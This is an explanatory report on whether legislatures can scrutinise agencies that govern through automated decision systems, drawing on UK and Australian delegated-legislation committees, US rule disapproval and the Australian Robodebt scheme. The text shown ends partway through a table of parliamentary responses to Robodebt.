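# Can legislatures scrutinize executive agencies that govern through automated decision systems?

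## How legislatures check agency rules, and how policy gets into software

Legislative oversight is how an elected parliament or congress monitors the ministers, departments and agencies that carry out its laws. Much of it developed around written rules. A legislature passes an Act that empowers a minister or agency to fill in the details, and the minister or agency brings the resulting rules back to the legislature, where members can read, question and sometimes cancel them.

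Agencies now also settle many details in software. An automated decision system is software that makes an official decision about a person, such as whether to pay a benefit, or influences the official who makes it. Some of these systems follow fixed rules written by a programmer, while others rely on a model trained on past cases. Both kinds contain choices that affect thousands of people at once, often without review by any committee.

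### Why legislatures hand over the details

In *AI and Public Law* (2025), a lecture to British government lawyers, UK Supreme Court judge Lord Sales borrowed a textbook's explanation that officials need discretion because Acts cannot settle in advance the many "problems of detail" that come up. American scholars put more weight on expertise. Calo and Citron wrote in *The Automated Administrative State* (2021) that agencies hold enormous delegated power because they respond expertly and nimbly as conditions change.

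When legislatures give agencies the power to make rules, they attach conditions, which in the United States are mostly procedural. The law professor Danielle Citron, in *Technological Due Process* (2008), recounts how the Supreme Court rejected two broad grants of power to the President in 1935, later accepted very loose limits on such grants, and came to rely on the steps that agencies must follow when they make rules. Agencies must publish a draft, take comments from the public and give reasons for the final version. Parliaments in the British tradition instead insist on seeing the rules and keep a right to reject many of them.

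### The tools, and what sets each one off

Binding rules that ministers or agencies make under powers in an Act are called delegated legislation, and a single such rule is called an instrument. The basic control is laying, or tabling, in which the minister formally presents the instrument to the legislature. The minister also presents explanatory material, in which the executive tells members what the instrument does and why.

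Laying a rule before the legislature starts a time limit for acting on it. In the United Kingdom, the parent Act fixes the procedure. Some instruments need a vote of approval, while many others stand unless one of the two Houses votes against them, usually within 40 days. In Australia, the government must table most instruments within six sitting days of registering them. Any member then has 15 sitting days to give notice of a motion of disallowance, which is a vote by one chamber to cancel the instrument. If the chamber leaves that motion undecided for another 15 sitting days, the instrument lapses automatically. The American equivalent is called disapproval. Under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, agencies must send most new rules to both chambers and to the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit body. The chambers can then cancel a rule by a joint resolution, which the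 president may sign or veto.

During this period, a scrutiny committee reads the text. This standing committee checks bills or instruments against set principles, asking, for example, whether the Act authorises the rule and whether the rule takes away somebody's right of appeal. It usually doesn't consider the merits of the policy. An inquiry committee investigates a subject through evidence and hearings and then makes recommendations.

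| Tool | What members get from it | What sets it off |
|---|---|---|
| Laying or tabling | Sight of the rule | A minister or agency makes an instrument that the law requires it to lay |
| Scrutiny committee | Answers on legal basis, rights and clarity | A bill or instrument arrives, with its explanatory material |
| Disallowance or disapproval | Power to cancel the rule | A member moves against an instrument within the time limit |
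| Inquiry committee | Evidence, hearings, recommendations | Members choose a subject, often after complaints or press reports |
| Questions to ministers | An answer on the record | A member knows what to ask |
| Budget hearings | Officials' answers about spending | The yearly spending bills |
| Audit office | A report on records, performance and value for money | The auditor's own work plan, or a request from members |
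| Ombudsman | Findings on unfair or faulty administration | A complaint; in some countries, the ombudsman's own decision |

Disallowance is the only tool in the table that cancels a rule outright, but members seldom use it. Like laying and committee scrutiny, it applies only once there is a text. Inquiries, questions, audits and ombudsmen can cover any part of government, including software, but someone has to notice something first, and they usually produce a report or an answer that ministers may ignore. Budget hearings take place every year whether or not anything has gone wrong, although members mainly see sums of money there.

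### A threshold that nobody lays

Suppose a benefits agency's Act allows officials to check any claim that appears "suspicious", and no legal instrument defines the word. The agency receives 100,000 claims a year and buys a risk model, which is software that scores people or claims so that an agency can choose whom to check. The model gives each claim a score between 0 and 1, and a small team decides to treat claims scoring 0.8 or more as suspicious. Some months later, with a savings target to meet, the team lowers the threshold to 0.6.

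| | Threshold 0.8 | Threshold 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Claims the agency checks | 2,000 | 11,000 |
| Checked claims that turn out wrong | 600 | 1,320 |
| Checked claims that turn out correct | 1,400 | 9,680 |
| Share of checks that find an error | 30% | 12% |

The change catches 720 more faulty claims. It also puts 8,280 more people who claimed correctly through an investigation, and if the agency suspends payment while it checks, those people wait for money the state owes them. Reasonable politicians could disagree about whether that is a fair exchange, but they get no chance to debate it, because someone made the change by editing a number in a settings file, without amending the Act or any instrument under it.

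Nobody laid the threshold before the legislature, so the period for objecting to it never began and the scrutiny committee had nothing to review. A member could ask the minister about the threshold, but only if the member had heard of it. An ombudsman might notice a rise in complaints, though each complainant knows only that the agency picked their claim. The change is most likely to show up in the budget, because 9,000 extra checks at two hours each take 18,000 hours, or the work of about eleven full-time officials. If the check is an automatic letter demanding documents, it would not show up there either.

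Courts do little to fill the gap. The administrative lawyer Paul Daly points out in *Accountable Automated Decision-making* (2023) that a regulator owes a person no enforceable duty when it opens a file on them. Duties of fairness begin when the regulator takes concrete steps towards a sanction. Judges might step in if claimants could show a pattern, such as the targeting of one group, but Daly notes that claimants can rarely get the proof.

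The British government uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases to select cases for immigration officers to act on. *The Inscrutable Code?* (Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards, 2025) reports that the tool's filters cover nationality, age and at least one other legally protected characteristic, which the government blacked out in the documents it released.

### Where the choice can sit

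The invented agency could have put its threshold in any of six places, and the place determines who hears about a change.

- In the Act. Parliament would have to amend the Act to move the number, with a public debate. When legislatures do write about computers in Acts, they often use a computer-delegation provision, a section that allows a computer program to make decisions that the Act gives to an official. Daly cites examples in Britain's Social Security Act 1998 and Canada's immigration statute. Such a section settles whether a program may decide. It leaves the thresholds inside the program open.
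- In an instrument. The minister lays it, a scrutiny committee reads it and, where the parent Act allows, members can vote it down.
- In a published notice, on a website or in an official gazette. Journalists and claimants' groups can read it and complain. The agency can replace it the same afternoon, and members have no vote.
- In internal guidance, such as a staff manual or a training guide. Daly calls this soft law: it steers what officials do without binding them. Members see it if they ask for it.
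- In a vendor's configuration. The company that supplies the software sets a default, and the agency may never have consciously chosen it. Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards, drawing on a register kept by the Public Law Project, a British legal charity, count at least 55 automated systems in UK government. The developers of at least 29 are unknown or undisclosed.
- In the learned weights of a model, the internal numbers that training produces. Sales explains that a learning algorithm finds its own patterns in the data and does not tie its results to particular variables, so an official has no line of code to point to.

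Changes further down this list take less effort, and fewer people outside the agency learn of them. Learned weights can also shift policy without anyone deciding to. Suppose the invented agency leaves its threshold at 0.8 and retrains the model on newer data. The new version gives all claims slightly higher scores and sends 3,500 of them to investigators instead of 2,000. An auditor would find no official who had ordered the 1,500 additional investigations.

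Asking for the code does not always work. Citron describes a request under Texas open-records law for the data model behind the state's benefits system. Officials refused, and the state's attorney general agreed that disclosure would reveal confidential client information. Citron rejects that reasoning because the parts of a program that hold the rules contain no personal data.

### Citron: programmers who make rules

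Citron's article gives the theory behind these examples. Twentieth-century administrative law separated two kinds of agency action. When an agency decides one person's case, that person gets notice and a hearing. When it makes a rule for everyone, hearing everyone is impractical, so the public gets a chance to comment on a draft instead. An automated system does both at once, because it decides a person's case by applying whatever rule the programmers wrote. If their code departs from the official rule, they have made a new rule without publishing a draft, taking comments or giving reasons, and usually without realising it.

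Her main evidence is the Colorado Benefits Management System, which handled food stamps and Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. Between September 2004 and April 2007, programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into it. One denied Medicaid to patients with breast or cervical cancer based on income and asset limits that neither federal nor state law authorised. Another stopped food stamps for people with past drug problems, against Colorado law. These errors led to hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions and calculations. The system also made caseworkers record whether a homeless claimant was a "beggar", a category that no federal or state policy used.

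Part of the explanation is that programmers like yes-or-no questions, while benefits law is full of exceptions. Federal law at the time limited unemployed adults without children to three months of food stamps, subject to six exceptions that led to further exceptions. Citron saw an obvious temptation to code the three-month limit and leave out the exceptions. An omission can also have the effect of a rule. In 2005 Florida took applications for public assistance only through an online form. State law entitled relatives to apply on a child's behalf, but the form's menu had no option for them, and caseworkers had no power to override the system by substituting their own decision.

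American federal law defines a rule broadly, as an agency statement with future effect that implements, interprets or prescribes law or policy, and the courts look at what an agency does. Citron relies on a federal appeals court decision about a supposedly non-binding policy statement. The agency had followed it in about 292 of 300 cases, and the judges concluded that it was in fact a rule. On the same reasoning, code that applies one policy hundreds of thousands of times is a rule, whatever its writers meant. Citron adds that Congress gave power to agencies, which have in effect passed some of it to programmers, who have neither the authority to make policy nor the training for it. Neither agency heads nor the politicians above them can correct changes they cannot see.

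The Colorado evidence is strong, but it concerns mistakes, which state officials could find and fix by comparing the code with the law. The threshold example is harder because no law names the score at which a claim becomes suspicious, so 0.6 cannot be an error. Citron's article addresses this case by distinguishing rules from standards. A speed limit of fifty miles an hour is a rule, while a duty to drive reasonably is a standard, which leaves someone to weigh the circumstances. Software can apply only rules, so an agency that automates a standard has chosen to replace it with a rule, as when it uses a score of 0.6 to define "suspicious". Citron advised agencies not to use software for decisions that call for discretion, and to consider not automating any policy that had never been through rulemaking.

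She also proposed that vendors publish their source code, that agencies test it on cases written by independent experts, and that review boards let the public comment on a system's design. Legislators have only a small role in her proposals, mainly that they could require open code.

### Le Sueur, and parliament's own capacity

Andrew Le Sueur's *Robot Government* (2016), a chapter in a collection on Parliament, legislation and accountability, examines what automated decision-making implies for Parliament. Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards cite it when they doubt that Parliament can at present scrutinise automated government adequately. They argue that policymakers may work with engineers to produce a program, much as they work with drafters to produce a bill, and that both govern people but only the bill goes through Parliament. Commons select committees, which conduct inquiries, can examine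 a system once it is running but have little power to stop or change it. A crowded agenda, government majorities and little time for dissent also weaken scrutiny here, as they do in Parliament's other work.

A 2020 research paper from the parliament of New South Wales found little published on how automation affects parliament's own capacity, and later work still focuses more on the courts. Sales's lecture is about how judicial review will have to adapt. Daly's survey of ways to hold agencies to account covers legislation, soft law and judicial review, but does not list parliamentary committees.

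Sales explains that legislators have very often written officials' duties into Acts, even recent ones, without thinking about automation. He considers Parliament best placed to tell officials where automation is inappropriate, but doubts that it will find the time. Until it does, judges have to work out case by case how an Act written for human officials applies to a machine.

### Does software only apply the law?

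There is a respectable argument that legislatures need do nothing new. Software applies law that the legislature has already reviewed and passed, so reviewing the code would repeat that work. Officials have always turned vague words into rules of thumb, in manuals and office habits that no committee reviewed. Automation may even improve on these practices. Sales observes that no official in a welfare or immigration office could compare each decision with all the earlier ones, whereas a program can treat like cases alike and, if well designed, leave a record for reviewers.

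The British government has taken a similar position. When Lord Clement-Jones brought a bill on public-sector algorithms to the House of Lords in September 2024, ministers expressed reservations. Computer Weekly's *Lords debate government approach to automated decision-making* reports their argument that planned data reforms and an existing transparency standard already dealt with the concerns behind the bill. Canada's federal government also relies on a check inside the executive. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making uses a questionnaire to assign each new system one of four impact levels and requires stricter safeguards at the higher ones. Daly finds the framework helpful but objects that it carries no sanctions and does not cover older systems. He also suspects that Robodebt, an Australian debt-recovery system, might have avoided a high rating because its effects were reversible.

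The argument is right where the law itself fixes the answer. Suppose an Act grants a pension at 67 to anyone with ten years of contributions. A program that checks a birth date and a contribution record against those two numbers adds no policy if its code is correct, which an auditor can test. Citron accepts automation in such cases, where consistency matters more than discretion. But code can be wrong even when the law is clear. In Colorado, many of the rules were clear and the code still broke them.

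The argument also holds for software that only organises an office. American federal law exempts rules of agency organisation and procedure from rulemaking, and Tech Policy Press' *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules* distinguishes systems by what they do. A tool that stores case files needs no special review, but one that rules out certain arguments or defines what counts as a complete justification may work as a binding rule, even if its makers consider it office equipment.

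Where the law leaves a choice open, someone has to set a numerical threshold before the program can run. That number would go before a committee if a minister wrote it into an instrument, but not if an engineer typed it into a settings file. Defenders can reply that Parliament delegated the choice, using a loose word so that officials could exercise their judgment, and that the threshold is their judgment. That is a good answer on who may choose, but it does not explain the difference in scrutiny.

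The practical objections are stronger. A team may need to adjust a threshold every month, and publishing the exact figure helps people who want to stay just under it. Daly similarly thinks legislation in general is too static for a technology that keeps changing. But a legislature need not approve every number. It could set the range within which the agency may move the threshold, and require a regular written report, which a committee could read, on how many people the agency checked and how many of them had done nothing wrong.

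## How well scrutiny committees have worked on ordinary rules

The record of committees that review written rules is a fair guide to what a committee could achieve by reading reports about a threshold in a risk model. That record is long and well documented in the United Kingdom and Australia, where members hardly ever cancel an instrument. Critics take this as proof that scrutiny is a formality, while defenders say ministers fix problems before anyone needs to vote.

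### The British committees

Statutory instruments are the most common form of delegated legislation in Britain, where ministers and other authorised bodies make about 3,500 a year. The Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2020) estimates that only about 1,000 of these need Parliament's consideration. Many of the others are local and temporary, such as regulations that briefly keep aircraft away from one place.

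Under the negative procedure, the minister usually signs an instrument before Parliament sees it, and it stands unless one House annuls it within 40 days. Under the affirmative procedure, the minister normally lays a draft and cannot sign it until the Commons, and usually the Lords too, have approved it. About two-thirds of the instruments laid before Parliament are negative and 20 to 25 per cent are draft affirmatives, according to *Delegated Legislation*, a guide by the Hansard Society, a charity that studies Parliament. With very few exceptions, members cannot amend either kind.

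Three committees share the scrutiny work. The Lords' Delegated Powers and Regulatory Reform Committee examines bills, before any instrument is made under them. The Hansard Society explains that departments publish a memorandum with each bill, listing and justifying every rule-making power in it and proposing a procedure for each. The bill stage is Parliament's best chance to require an affirmative vote on rules made under a sensitive power.

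The Joint Committee on Statutory Instruments, with members from both Houses, checks instruments on legal grounds and does not consider policy. It asks whether the minister had the power to make the instrument, whether the drafting is defective and whether the text applies to past events without authority. The committee's *Scrutinising Statutory Instruments* (2026) records that it examined 1,324 instruments in the 2024–26 parliamentary session and reported 138 of them, about 10%, to the two Houses. The rate varied widely between departments. The committee reported 8 of the Ministry of Defence's 22 instruments and none of the tax authority's 18.

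The Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee examines the policy behind instruments and has told peers since 2003 which ones deserve their attention. Its *13th Report of Session 2026–27* (October 2026) singled out three instruments, including draft regulations for a database of privately rented homes, and added short notes on ten more. Parliament's online Procedure Browser listed 6,596 instruments that the committee had considered by June 2026. The committee had no comment on at least 3,696 of them and wrote only an information paragraph on at least 1,941 more. That leaves fewer than a thousand, or about one in seven, that might have drawn a stronger response.

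### Sixteen rejections since 1950

The UK Parliament has rejected 16 of more than 169,000 instruments since 1950, 11 in the Commons and five in the Lords. The Lords Constitution Committee quoted these Hansard Society figures in *The Legislative Process* (2018), and the Society's count was still 16 in June 2022. The overall rate is about one in 10,000, but this understates how often Parliament rejects the instruments it considers, because many never come before it. If a third did throughout the period, the rate is closer to one in 3,500.

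In the Commons, the government controls the timetable and so decides whether MPs debate a negative instrument. Fox and Fowler (2021), in *End-of-session SI debate spree highlights shortcomings of scrutiny process*, counted more than 800 such instruments in the 2019–21 session. MPs debated eight of them, five after the 40-day period for rejecting them had ended, when the legal effect of a vote to reject is uncertain. MPs also sought few debates, tabling motions against only 13 instruments. But four of the 11 motions tabled by the Leader of the Opposition were never debated.

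Affirmative instruments must be debated, but the debates are often short. Vangimalla and West (2022) found in *Living on a prayer (motion)* that the Commons spent a median of 20 minutes debating an affirmative instrument, compared with 70 minutes for negative instruments debated at members' request.

The Lords can force a vote more easily but hold back under a convention, dating from 1968, that peers should reject instruments rarely or never. The *Strathclyde Review* (Strathclyde, 2015) found that members understood this convention in different ways. In February 2026, peers voted by 295 to 62 against a motion to reject regulations under the Public Order Act 2023 about interference with key national infrastructure (Church in Parliament, *Votes*, 2026).

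Some of the recorded rejections were not defeats for the government. In a list of known cases that a minister gave the Lords (*HL Deb 06 March 2002 vol 632 cc23-5WA*, 2002), six of the 17 Commons entries were votes on the government's own motion. In November 1969, the government asked MPs to turn down four of its own draft orders on constituency boundaries. The minister warned that the list might be incomplete, and it does not match other counts. It omits four annulments in 1951 that Fox and Fowler include, and it contains a railway order that MPs voted down in 1996, although the Hansard Society dates the last Commons rejection to 1979. Even a generous count comes to about two dozen rejections.

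The 16 do not include the best-known defeat of recent decades. In October 2015, the government wanted to use an affirmative instrument to cut tax credits, which were payments to people on low incomes. Instead of rejecting the instrument, peers voted to postpone considering it until ministers had produced an independent analysis and a plan to protect those who would lose money. The government later abandoned the measure. It also commissioned a review by Lord Strathclyde, which proposed that the Commons should be able to overrule the Lords on instruments.

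### Undertakings in Australia

The Australian Senate's scrutiny committee dates from 1932. Three of its six members come from the government and three from other parties. A government senator chairs it, and a law professor advises it. It tests every instrument against 13 principles and does not consider the merits of the policy. Among other things, it asks whether the parent Act authorises the instrument, whether the rule-maker consulted those affected, whether people can get an independent review of decisions, and whether the matter belongs in an Act instead. One principle concerns rights that depend on loosely defined official powers, and the committee now uses it to question automated decisions as well.

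The committee's power to move disallowance gives its letters some force. The Senate Standing Committee for the Scrutiny of Delegated Legislation's *Guidelines* (2024) set out the sequence:

1. The committee's staff write to the agency, which generally has a week to reply.
2. If the answer does not settle the matter, or the concern is serious, the committee writes to the minister, who has two weeks, and publishes the exchange.
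3. If the 15 sitting days for a disallowance motion are about to run out, the chair gives a "protective" notice of such a motion, which keeps the Senate's power alive for another 15.
4. The minister or agency promises a change, which the committee calls an undertaking, or gives a satisfactory explanation, and the chair withdraws the notice.

The last two steps can happen within days. The chair gave notice against a set of parking rules on 10 February 2025 and withdrew it on 13 February, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Disallowance alert 2025* (2025).

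The Senate Standing Committee for the Scrutiny of Delegated Legislation's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) gives the results for a full year.

| Australian Senate committee, 2024 | Number |
|---|---|
| Instruments examined | 1,500 |
| Instruments that raised a concern | 348 |
| Issues raised with agencies | 175 |
| Issues raised with ministers | 79 |
| Undertakings obtained | 93 |
| Undertakings to amend the explanatory statement | 85 |
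| Undertakings to amend or revoke the instrument | 7 |
| Protective notices given | 9 |
| Protective notices later withdrawn | 9 |

Disallowance thus worked only as a threat, which produced promises. But 85 of the 93 promises concerned the explanatory statement that comes with the instrument. A better statement is useful because it records how the government means to use a power and what safeguards apply, but it doesn't change the rule. Only seven promises would change an instrument, out of the 1,500 instruments that the committee examined.

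Ministers and agencies had carried out 65 of the 93 promises (70%) by the end of the year, compared with 48% in 2023. In August 2024, the committee began publishing a list of promises outstanding for more than 90 days and writing to the ministers and agencies responsible, which may explain part of the improvement.

Yearly changes in the number of concerns are a poor measure of how well agencies write rules. The committee complained to agencies about the quality of explanatory material 103 times in 2023 and seven times in 2024, mainly because it had decided to make that complaint only in the worst cases. Complaints to agencies about consultation rose from 2% to 31% of the total after the committee clarified its guidelines. The 348 instruments also include many whose wording was not the problem, such as the 97 that the committee objected to because the law exempts them from disallowance. The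 Senate could not cancel any of the 221 exempt instruments the committee examined that year.

### American rules and the change of president

The US Congress has no committee that checks every agency rule against fixed principles. It can cancel rules under the Congressional Review Act, and it has done so in bursts. Agencies issue several thousand rules a year, and Congress and the president cancelled 20 in total from 1996 to the end of 2024.

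| Period | Rules cancelled | New president |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 1 | George W. Bush, after Clinton |
| 2017–18 | 16 | Trump, after Obama |
| 2021 | 3 | Biden, after Trump |
| January to June 2025 | at least 16 | Trump, after Biden |

Congress went on to cancel more in late 2025, including federal land-use plans that the agency had never submitted to it as rules.

The pattern follows from the design of the Act. A joint resolution needs the president's signature, and presidents seldom agree to cancel their own agencies' rules. Barack Obama vetoed all five resolutions that reached him. But when an agency sends Congress a rule in roughly the last 60 working days of a session, members get a new period to act on it in the next session. A new president whose party controls both chambers can therefore cancel the previous administration's late rules, and the Senate can pass the resolution by a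 simple majority. Obama had a Democratic Congress when he took office in 2009, but it cancelled no rules.

A high number of cancellations here is weak evidence of careful scrutiny, because a rule's chance of cancellation depends heavily on when the agency finished it. Agencies plan for this, and in the spring of 2024 several hurried to complete contested rules so that the rules would fall outside the period the next Congress could review.

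### What inquiry committees get

Inquiry committees cannot cancel anything, so researchers have to measure them by what happens to their recommendations. In *Assessing the Impact of Parliamentary Oversight Committees* (2013), Meghan Benton and Meg Russell followed seven House of Commons select committees from 1997 to 2010. They sorted recommendations by how much change each demanded, compared them with the government's official replies, looked for evidence that the government had acted, and interviewed people on both sides.

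The government accepted about 40% of the recommendations and carried out a similar share. Calls for small changes succeeded more often, but around a third of calls for significant changes also succeeded. These are respectable results for bodies that can only advise. The figures don't prove that the committees caused the changes, since ministers may already have planned some of them, and a committee can raise its success rate by recommending things it expects the government to accept.

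Benton and Russell thought the count also missed much of the committees' influence. Committees brought evidence together, kept neglected subjects in view and exposed failures. Benton and Russell's interviews also suggested that officials took more care over a decision when they feared they might have to defend it before a committee.

Examples of success are easier to find than success rates. The UK Parliament's *What did Lords Select Committees do in 2024/25?* describes how a committee asked for a debate on Britain's 100-year partnership agreement with Ukraine, and the government granted the first significant extension of the period for scrutinising a treaty. The House chose this example itself, so it shows that such a request can work but not how often.

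### Does rare rejection mean weak scrutiny?

The political scientist Carl Friedrich called the kind of influence that Benton and Russell's interviewees described "anticipated reactions". An official who expects an objection changes course early, so the objection never comes. Rejection rates don't measure this influence. Two parliaments that each received 1,000 instruments a year and rejected none would have the same rejection rate, even if ministers in one rewrote 50 drafts after warnings from the committee's lawyers and nobody in the other read the instruments.

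In Britain, the Joint Committee's lawyers probably prevent many errors that never appear in its statistics. Departments routinely send draft affirmative instruments to the lawyers before laying them, so that they can correct mistakes. Only one of the 138 instruments that the committee reported in 2024–26 was a draft affirmative. Even if such drafts made up just a tenth of the 1,324 instruments it examined, the overall reporting rate of 10% would have produced about 14. The early check may not explain the whole gap, because departments may also take more trouble over texts that a minister has to defend in debate.

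Ministers also correct or withdraw instruments after laying them. The Hansard Society's *Reflections on the Strathclyde Review* found that the government had corrected 32 instruments and withdrawn 16 in the session then under way. Some of those had defects, and in other cases ministers could see they would lose the vote.

Committees without a veto have won concessions too. Under a 2018 law on leaving the European Union, one committee in each House could recommend that a negative instrument become affirmative, and the government could refuse if it explained why. By mid-November of that year, the Lords committee had recommended this for six instruments and the Commons committee for 11, mostly the same ones. Ministers had accepted four of the Lords committee's recommendations and six of the Commons committee's, had refused none and had yet to answer the rest.

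Most of this influence concerns legality, clarity and procedure, where ministers lose little by giving way because a department gains nothing from a defective regulation that a court might strike down. On policy, the minister usually wants exactly what the critics object to and will give it up only under a credible threat. The Hansard Society's *Written evidence to the House of Commons European Scrutiny Committee* (2022) calls the risk of rejection "negligible" and argues that this, together with the ban on amendments, discourages members from scrutinising instruments at all. The Constitution Committee similarly concluded that without a genuine risk of defeat Parliament did little more than rubber-stamp them. The government gave up its tax credit cuts after peers voted against it.

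Timing weakens the threat further. Of 588 negative instruments that the Hansard Society tracked in 2015–16, 429 were due to take effect within 40 days of laying, before members' time to object had run out. In early March 2023, the period for overturning two disputed instruments ended before MPs had debated either, according to the Hansard Society's *Why MPs need our proposals to reform the delegated legislation system*. One concerned trade between Great Britain and Northern Ireland, and the other blocked Scottish legislation on gender recognition.

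So the rejection rate alone shows little about how well committees work. Committees improve the legal quality of rules and get ministers to explain them better, but there is much less evidence that they change policy. Better evidence would have to come from drafts before and after a committee's comments, and from rules that ministers considered and dropped. Much of this is unavailable. For example, the Australian committee does not publish its correspondence with agencies, which covered 175 of the 254 issues it raised in 2024.

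The Hansard Society's *Proposals for a New System for Delegated Legislation* (2023) would let MPs approve an instrument on condition that the minister makes stated changes. A joint committee would first sort instruments so that members could focus on the few that matter. The reform could make Parliament's influence stronger and easier to see, because MPs could demand changes without rejecting an instrument outright, and the vote would record what Parliament had asked for.

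### Rules that committees never receive

All these methods depend on somebody sending the committee a document, and British committees have complained for years about rules that arrive in other forms or not at all. On 24 November 2021, the Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee and the Delegated Powers and Regulatory Reform Committee published reports on the balance of power between Parliament and government. The first, *Government by Diktat*, objected that ministers were using instruments for policy that belonged in Acts. The second, *Democracy Denied?*, criticised "skeleton" bills, which give ministers powers instead of stating a policy. It also criticised what it called disguised legislation: guidance, directions, codes and notices that people must in practice obey, although Parliament often has no procedure for checking them. An agency can put a threshold in similar documents, such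 as published notices and staff manuals. Solicitors Journal's *The quiet expiry of Brexit’s delegated powers* quotes the Delegated Powers Committee's view that power had "for some time been shifting away from Parliament".

The Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee recently came across such a power by accident. Changes to Britain's Immigration Rules go before Parliament as formal statements. In 2026 the Home Office made an error in one of these statements. While examining how the department had dealt with it, the committee found that the Home Secretary can also change how the rules apply by publishing a concession, with much the same effect as a formal change. Parliament has no vote on a concession, and the government need not inform it of one. The committee did not dispute that an Act gave the Home Office this power. In the *Twelfth Report*, members asked how Parliament could contest a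 concession, whether the department should do more to publicise each one, and why immigration law needed such a power, and the committee put these questions to the department by letter.

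## Robodebt: an Australian debt system that never came before Parliament

Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Australian government's Robodebt scheme, officially called the Online Compliance Intervention, demanded money from welfare recipients by a method that no Act or instrument authorised, whereas Britain's Home Office had an Act behind its concessions. The scheme wrongly claimed at least 1.763 billion Australian dollars from about 433,000 people, according to the Federal Court's ruling on compensation, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026).

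### How a correct declaration became a debt

Two departments shared responsibility for welfare. The Department of Human Services ran Centrelink, which pays benefits, while the Department of Social Services looked after policy and the law. Benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, so recipients declared their earnings every two weeks. The tax office held only a total for the year. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), an investigation of people involved in the scheme, describes how Human Services compared the two records:

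1. It took a person's employment income for a whole tax year from the tax office.
2. Its software divided that income equally among the year's 26 fortnights. This is income averaging.
3. The software compared the average with the income the person had declared for each fortnight. If the average was higher, the department inferred that the person had hidden the difference.
4. The department invited the person to prove otherwise.
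5. If the person could not, the department demanded repayment of the benefit that the supposed extra income would have ruled out.

Suppose a person earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and earns nothing for the other half, and declares it all correctly. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the full benefit is $500 a fortnight and that a recipient loses 50 cents of it for each dollar of fortnightly income above $100.

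| | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights out of work | Whole year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income earned and declared | $2,000 each | $0 | $26,000 |
| Income after averaging | $1,000 each | $1,000 each | $26,000 |
| Benefit paid | $0 | $500 each | $6,500 |
| Debt | $0 | $450 each | $5,850 |

The person's declared income matches the tax record to the dollar, yet averaging leaves them owing 90% of the benefit they received. Averaging is accurate for someone on a steady wage, so the errors fell on people with casual, seasonal or interrupted work. A shift worker in youth care told a Senate committee that they never knew what their next pay would be, and that Centrelink had told them to guess.

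Under averaging, a person who did not reply or could not find old payslips got a debt. The method would have done less harm if officials had used it only to decide whose records to check. The Parliament of Australia's *Conclusions and recommendations*, the last chapter of a Senate committee's 2017 report, lists some of the obstacles these people faced. The department sent letters without checking addresses and treated silence as a refusal to cooperate. It pursued debts up to six years old, although its own website advised people to keep records for six months. It also automatically added a 10% recovery fee. To collect the debts, it cut later benefit payments, seized tax refunds and took money from bank accounts. The senators saw a conflict of interest, because the department recovered more money when people found it harder to prove their income.

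### Where the rule sat

Under the Social Security Act 1991, a debt arises "if, and only if" a person was not entitled to the benefit they received, as lawyers for Victoria Legal Aid argued in the case that ended the scheme. Entitlement depended on the person's income in the fortnight concerned. The Act gave the department no power to prove a debt by averaging income, and no minister made an instrument granting that power.

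The averaging rule existed only in the software's design and in papers for ministers. Nobody had to lay it before Parliament, so no scrutiny committee read it and no senator could move to disallow it. Like the faulty rules in Colorado's benefits system, it contradicted a law that was already clear. Programmers had added most of the Colorado rules by mistake, but Australian officials had been warned in writing before the scheme began.

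### The legal warning that disappeared

In late 2014, Human Services began discussing the idea with Social Services, which consulted its in-house lawyers. The lawyers replied in November that averaging might be inconsistent with the Act, which required officials to look at actual fortnightly income. Policy staff added that debts calculated this way could be wrong. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry with power to compel evidence, traced what happened to this advice over the next four months.

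- On 16 January 2015, Human Services told its minister, Marise Payne, that the plan might need a change in the law.
- On 12 February, officials sent a formal brief to Payne and to Scott Morrison, then Minister for Social Services and later prime minister. They reported Social Services' view that the plan would need legislation.
- On 20 February, Morrison signed the brief. He agreed that the two departments should develop the plan and work on the necessary legal changes.
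- By 3 March, officials had drafted the budget proposal. It contained no mention of averaging or legal risk, and it stated that legislation was not required.
- On 25 March, the Expenditure Review Committee, a group of Cabinet ministers that approves spending, accepted the proposal.

The proposal said that "the new approach will not change how income is assessed or overpayments calculated." The Royal Commission concluded that this was false and that no reader without inside knowledge could have realised the plan involved averaging. Social Services had dropped its objection because Human Services had apparently given up averaging.

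The Royal Commission found that Morrison knew the plan still relied on averaging and had recently been told that it needed legislation. It found that he should have asked why that advice had apparently been reversed, and that by not asking he allowed Cabinet to be misled. It referred six people, including Morrison, to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which found that he and three others had not engaged in corrupt conduct. The anti-corruption commission found that a general manager in Human Services had acted corruptly by intentionally misleading Social Services staff while they prepared the proposal.

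The most important question in the proposal for Parliament was whether the scheme needed legislation. If officials had answered yes, the government would have had to introduce a bill, and members would have debated averaging in 2015. Officials answered no in a confidential document, and nobody outside the government could check their answer.

The Royal Commission recommended that every budget proposal state whether it needs new legislation, include any legal advice on that question, and state whether the government's own solicitor agrees. The National Anti-Corruption Commission reports that the government has made these changes. They give Cabinet better information but do not require anyone to show the legal advice to Parliament. Ending the special protection for Cabinet papers under freedom-of-information law would have helped members of Parliament more, but the government did not adopt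 that proposal. In its formal response, it accepted the Royal Commission's 56 numbered recommendations, at least in principle, including one to consider a general law on automated decisions.

### What Parliament did

Members of Parliament encountered the scheme many times, and some of their work led to changes. None of it ended the averaging.

| Tool | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | May 2015 | Savings target, with no mention of averaging |
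| Legislation on welfare debts | 2016 | End of a six-year limit on recovery |
| Complaints to ministers | From 2016 | A temporary pause in early 2017, amid wider public criticism |
| Estimates hearings | From 2017 | Officials' answers on the record |
| Ombudsman's investigation | Early 2017 | Better letters and an end to the automatic fee, but a finding that the system followed the law |
| First Senate inquiry | February to June 2017 | Call for suspension, which the government rejected |
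| Second Senate inquiry | 2019 to 2022 | Six reports and a call for a Royal Commission |

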